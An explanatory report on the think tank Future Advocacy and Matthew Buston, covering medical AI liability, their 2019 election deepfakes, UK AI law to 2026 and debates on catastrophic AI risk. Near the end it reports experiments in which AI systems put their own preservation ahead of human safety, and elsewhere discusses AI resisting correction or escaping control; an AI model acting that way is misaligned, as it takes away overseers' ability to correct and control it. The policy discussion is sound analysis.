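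**Liability.** Fenech and Buston thought it reasonable to hold the clinician responsible for a mistake while AI only assists. As the software acts more independently, they thought liability should move towards the manufacturer, provided the clinician used it exactly as intended. The hospital might also be liable for deploying it badly. A harmed patient may be unable to prove that an opaque algorithm caused the harm. Fenech and Buston therefore suggested that courts might come to presume the manufacturer at fault unless it showed otherwise, as courts have sometimes done with machinery.

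The first part of this has a weakness. Manufacturers write the statement of what their product is for, so a company can leave the liability with the doctor by calling its product "assistive", even if busy doctors nearly always follow the software's advice. The paper mentions such complacency as a safety problem but does not connect it with liability.

By 2020 there was a clear example of the bias that Future Advocacy had asked about. American hospitals were using an algorithm to decide which patients needed extra care, and black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. Fenech and Buston expected a similar problem between countries. Most advanced heart scans come from specialist centres in rich countries, so software trained on them may be less accurate for patients elsewhere, or its makers may not sell it there. Poorer patients in rich countries could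 miss out for the same reasons.

The 2018 report had also warned that health regulators might clash with new AI bodies. No clash followed, but Fenech and Buston still found the field crowded and thought responsibilities needed to be clearer. They had also concluded that ethical principles were necessary but not sufficient. After the health department published a code of conduct in September 2018, developers wanted to know how to comply with it. NHSX, the government unit for NHS technology, issued practical guidance in October 2019, and Future Advocacy contributed the material on transparency. Unlike with the Lords report, there is a record of Future Advocacy's work entering government policy, although as guidance and not law.

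Future Advocacy was less ambitious about international governance. Fenech and Buston described a joint project of the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union to set common tests for medical AI, but did not propose a new international body or treaty. The Lords committee had called for a global summit to agree norms for AI. Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 on the narrower subject of safety in the most advanced models.

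### The fake election videos

On 12 November 2019, a month before a general election, Future Advocacy and the artist Bill Posters released two deepfakes, videos in which AI imitates a real person. In one, Prime Minister Boris Johnson endorsed the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, and in the other Corbyn endorsed Johnson. Digital Trends described the Johnson video as an ordinary stump speech for the first 20 seconds, until the endorsement. Both figures then revealed that they were deepfakes. Business Insider's *Boris Johnson appears to endorse Jeremy Corbyn for prime minister* (2019) reported that the think tank had made the footage for the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire programme.

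Areeq Chowdhury, Future Advocacy's head of think tank, spoke for the organisation in Bill Posters' press release *‘Deep Fakes’ of UK Politicians Call for Policies to Combat Misinformation* (2019), in which Buston does not appear. Chowdhury called on all parties to update the law on deepfakes, fake news and "dark political adverts online", and argued that politicians had left too much to technology companies. He did not say what the new laws should contain, and Future Advocacy used the deepfake videos to ask the public for ideas. Bill Posters called for a complete ban on micro-targeted political advertising.

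The videos risked spreading the misinformation they warned about, because anyone could cut a clip off before the reveal. Chowdhury justified them by saying that "shock and humour" would educate the public and put pressure on lawmakers. The makers had also built the correction into the videos and picked an endorsement that few people would believe.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested something similar in 2020 on about 2,000 people in Britain, using a deepfake of Barack Obama that also ended with a reveal. People who saw clips without the reveal were no more likely to be fooled than those who saw the whole video, but they were more likely to be unsure whether it was real. This suggests that a trimmed Johnson clip was more likely to confuse people than to deceive them. Confusion is still harmful because politicians can use it to dismiss genuine footage as fake, a worry that Big Issue's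 *Forget fake news* raised about these videos.

The Canary, a left-wing news site, objected that the videos were "shallowfakes", a lower-tech kind of fake, rather than deepfakes, and found Corbyn's voice comically bad. An impressionist, Darren Altman, did provide the voices. But Bill Posters described the videos as "AI synthesised" and credited the company CannyAI, and if software generated the pictures, "deepfake" is the usual word for them. The Canary made a stronger point when it said that a better fake would have been a scarier warning.

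The most serious criticism came from Prospect (2019), which argued that politicians should look at the harm deepfakes were already doing to women whose faces people had put into pornography. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, had found 14,678 of them online that year and classed 96% as non-consensual pornography. Chowdhury had called deepfakes a threat to "society more widely", and Bill Posters had said that misinformation put everyone's human rights at risk, but neither mentioned sexual images in the press release. A video about an election was a reasonable way to get politicians' attention during one, but it left out nearly all the known victims of deepfakes.

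Parliament has since acted on some of this. The Elections Act 2022 requires many online political adverts to show who is behind them. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create them.

### British law in 2026

Britain still has no general AI law in December 2026, more than eight years after the Lords committee advised against one "at this stage". Lord Holmes, who had asked Buston for his one recommendation, now wants a bill covering all sectors. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), another peer took up his suggestion and proposed that a committee of both Houses take evidence on it. Breese (2026) writes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they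 should cover.

In October ministers tried to add powers over AI companies to a bill on cyber security. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A month later MPs were still complaining that no such powers existed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous systems. It also listed liability and redress, which Fenech and Buston had tried to work out for medicine.

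Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British AI law in December, telling the BBC that it was not something any one country could pass and that it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The European Union has passed such a law, but its market is much larger, so an American company would lose less by withholding a model from Britain alone. The risk of losing access would also depend on what the law required. A duty to report incidents or tell people when AI is making decisions about them would give companies far less reason to stay away than a requirement to license every new model.

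## Long-term and catastrophic risk, 2016 to 2026

The argument over a British AI law is partly about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could harm a whole society or even humanity, for instance by escaping human control. Buston did not say whether this possibility deserved policymakers' attention in his 2016 article for company directors or his 2017 evidence to the Lords. He expected AI to have very large effects, but this was not a warning of catastrophe.

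### Large effects and catastrophe

Buston wrote in Board Agenda that people underestimate long-term change because they draw a straight line from the present, when progress is more likely to follow an exponential curve. Suppose some measure of what AI can do grows by 40% a year. A forecaster who adds the first year's gain each year will expect it to reach 5 times its starting level after ten years, but with compound growth it reaches about 29 times. After two years the two figures are still close, at 1.8 and 1.96 times, so the mistake is hard to notice early on.

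This argument is about how much will change, not whether the change will be good or bad. Predicting a catastrophe would require further claims, such as that AI might pursue aims its makers did not intend and that people might be unable to stop it in time. Buston made neither claim. He listed jobs, opaque decisions and privacy as challenges. But he was writing for directors, who could do something about customer data and very little about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), so his list is weak evidence of what he thought about the larger risk.

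The one-paragraph summary of "An Intelligent Future?" published by Stop Killer Robots doesn't mention losing control of AI either, though a summary that short could easily have left the subject out. It does mention AI replacing humans in military decisions, but that is a different problem, because a government that lets a weapon choose its targets gives up control deliberately.

Buston's remark to the Lords about industrial inequality, fascism and war came closer to describing a catastrophic risk, because he added that the uneven impact of automation could again have "profound human, social and political consequences". Harm on that scale would count as catastrophic, but he did not forecast another war, and the danger he described came from people's reaction to inequality rather than from uncontrollable machines.

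According to the UK Parliament transcript, he also expected automation to speed up because companies "and indeed militaries" were investing so much in AI. He did not treat this as a reason to slow down, called himself "an absolute optimist" and wanted the government to invest heavily in AI, "pouring fuel on the fire" of British computer scientists and technology companies. He did not ask for safety research as part of that investment, as someone worried about losing control of AI might have, but the peers' questions were about work, education and data, not safety.

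Richard Susskind, another witness at the same session, made a much bolder forecast. He expected that after the 2020s machines would match people in reasoning and physical skill, and would also detect and express emotions. His concern was who would own the wealth, rather than whether people could control the machines. Someone can expect human-level AI without expecting a catastrophe, and Buston's forecast had not gone as far as Susskind's.

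Future Advocacy's 2018 report was about health, so it was not an obvious place to discuss superintelligence. In 2019 Buston's colleague Areeq Chowdhury warned of a danger to democracy as a whole, telling Big Issue that the dismissal of genuine footage as fake was "the big threat". He admitted he did not know the answer. This was his statement rather than Buston's, and it concerned people misusing AI.

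### The evidence to MPs in May 2016

Parliament had already received evidence on catastrophic risk when Buston began writing about AI. Four organisations had sent joint written evidence to the Commons inquiry on robotics and AI: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Oxford institute, appeared before the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 24 May 2016, five months before "An Intelligent Future?" came out.

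Nicola Blackwood, then the committee's chair, asked how close general-purpose intelligent machines were. Cotton-Barratt replied that in several surveys the average AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they also knew the technology better than outsiders.

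Buston thought it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions, and that legislators should not attempt them. He did not ask MPs to ban or license anything, but he wanted Parliament to check that any rules it made for current systems would still work if AI became much more capable, because rules tend to last. One possible principle was that a machine could make small decisions alone but should consult a human about large ones.

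He also wanted the government to support research into alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human interests. He said reasonable people disagreed about how hard this would be, but it would be wrong to assume it was easy. He accepted that research is easier once a technology exists and people can study it, and he thought that for most technologies it would be too early to start. He made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme.

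Cotton-Barratt shared Buston's worry about black boxes and argued that better tools for understanding these systems would make it safer to give very advanced ones autonomy. Research on such tools could therefore also have helped the defendants and customers Buston had in mind, although he did not make this connection.

Others also argued for long-term preparation that year. Price (2016), in *We need the best of human intelligence to make the best of artificial intelligence*, wrote that most specialists thought human-level AI more likely than not within the century. He added that machines might far exceed that level because, unlike human brains, they do not have to fit through the birth canal or run on 20 watts. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, called superintelligence a "speculative prospect" but tried to identify which considerations policy should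 give more weight if it arrived.

CSER also contributed to the Lords inquiry at which Buston testified. According to CSER, its researchers helped the philosopher Simon Beard with his written evidence, and its sister centre at Cambridge submitted its own.

### Should near-term harms come first?

In May 2016 the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked the scientists who spoke before Cotton-Barratt did whether AI could get out of control as it does in the film "Terminator". They mostly favoured concentrating on the present, and gave three different reasons.

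Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, warned that if the debate went too far "down the sci-fi route", people would miss the effects on jobs and growth. This is a reasonable concern when few ministers understand AI or have much time for it. It is a less persuasive objection to what Cotton-Barratt wanted, since a modest research programme would hardly have stopped anyone from planning for redundancies.

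Nick Jennings, a computer scientist on the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, thought the danger was too remote. He said nobody in the room would be troubled by it in their lifetime, because researchers did not know how to build such a system. That was much more confident than the surveys justified, and it looks worse now. In January 2026 a government minister told the Lords that some experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, by 2030. Jennings still wanted public discussion to start at once, so that people would know the facts before forming opinions.

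Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, made the best argument, which was that people would prevent the worst scenarios if they regulated the technology properly as it developed. His model was civil aviation, where investigators study each accident and passengers trust the results. His colleague Stephen Muggleton similarly thought engineers could find where a learning system had failed and retrain it.

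This is enough only if people can still correct the mistake afterwards. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could learn from crashes. A biased hospital algorithm can be terrible for patients, but the hospital can still replace it. If an AI system could resist correction, or cause irreversible damage the first time it failed, learning from accidents would not work. A 2023 UK Government discussion paper took a middle position, that reducing the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models) now is likely to be good preparation for "some future risks". That seems right for testing and security, which can help against both kinds of harm, but retraining drivers does nothing to make an AI system controllable.

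At a later parliamentary event, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson concluded, according to CSER, that good outcomes depended on focusing on people and not just on the technology. Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, took the opposing side. He replied that there was a very real chance of a general AI superior to humans, despite what earlier speakers had said.

Bryson also criticised universal basic income, which she thought would further weaken the importance of individuals and their communities. Buston had praised trials of the idea, although he had told the Lords that income alone would not replace the sense of purpose people get from work. The two disagreed about this solution even though both put near-term problems first.

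Buston worked almost entirely on near-term problems, but he never argued in his article or his evidence that they should take priority over catastrophic risk, so he does not belong among the people who dismissed it.

### Buston's work after 2020

By 2022, Buston's policy work for Jamie Oliver had included campaigns to protect British food standards in trade deals and restrict junk food advertising to children, according to an NFU profile. The profile describes Future Advocacy as an advocacy and communications agency and does not mention AI.

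He kept some connection with the subject as a member of the ethics board of Profusion, a data consultancy. Beatrice, in *Data and HR experts form pioneering ethics board to tackle misuse of AI*, wrote that the board was meant to guide the technology industry on problems such as privacy, security and the responsible use of AI. Profusion, in *Data Ethics Advisory Board*, thanks the board for supporting the "Good Data Guide", which the company produced with the law firm Pinsent Masons over two years.

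At the guide's London launch, Profusion's chief executive, Natalie Cramp, said people could not trust the makers of large language models, which power chatbots, to "mark their own homework". Computing attributes the remark to her alone, so it is not evidence of Buston's opinion.

Buston himself made no known public statement on AI after 2020, including in response to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 or the Bletchley summit a year later. He may have discussed the risks privately with clients or on Profusion's board.

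Future Advocacy began teaching campaigners to use the new tools. Ticket Tailor's *Training* advertises a one-day course in Brussels in May 2025 on using AI for research, strategy, messages and videos. The organisers promised to cover ethics and ways to "minimise risks and biases". These are the risks of a charity using a chatbot badly, and such a course has little reason to cover the control of superintelligence. The advertisement calls Buston "a top UK AI influencer" and mentions his appearances before parliamentary committees, but does not give his views on the newer models.

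### British policy on catastrophic risk

The government has since done much of what Cotton-Barratt asked for in 2016. In 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to study and test the most advanced models. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Leong said for the government that the institute had tested more than 30 of them. He also said that its Alignment Project would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable and making it follow human instructions (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

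Leong told peers that ministers were preparing for possible rapid progress and did not know how AI would develop even over the next five years. He also described a unit with around £500 million to support British AI start-ups, about 33 times the maximum he gave for the alignment fund. Ministers were putting far more money into building a domestic industry than into this particular research programme, though the comparison is a little unfair because the institute has its own budget for safety work and start-ups need more capital than academics do.

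Lord Clement-Jones thought research and testing were not enough. He had chaired the committee that heard Buston in 2017 and advised against AI-specific regulation the following year. Now he wanted binding legislation before AGI or superintelligence arrived, and had signed the AI Red Lines initiative, a call for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviour of AI. He cited a report by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that systems in experiments had put their own preservation ahead of human safety. Such experiments usually use artificial situations, so they are better evidence that the behaviour is possible than of how often it would happen. Clement-Jones also complained that renaming the institute had confused safety with security.

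He disagreed with Leong mainly about whom to regulate. Leong wanted most AI regulated "at the point of use", by the bodies that already oversee areas such as data protection and equality. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

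Regulation at the point of use suits the cases Buston had written about, in which a court, hospital or employer uses software to make decisions about people. It is much less suited to a model that becomes dangerous during training or testing, because there may be no customer for a regulator to inspect. The powers ministers sought in October 2026 would let them examine the developers themselves.
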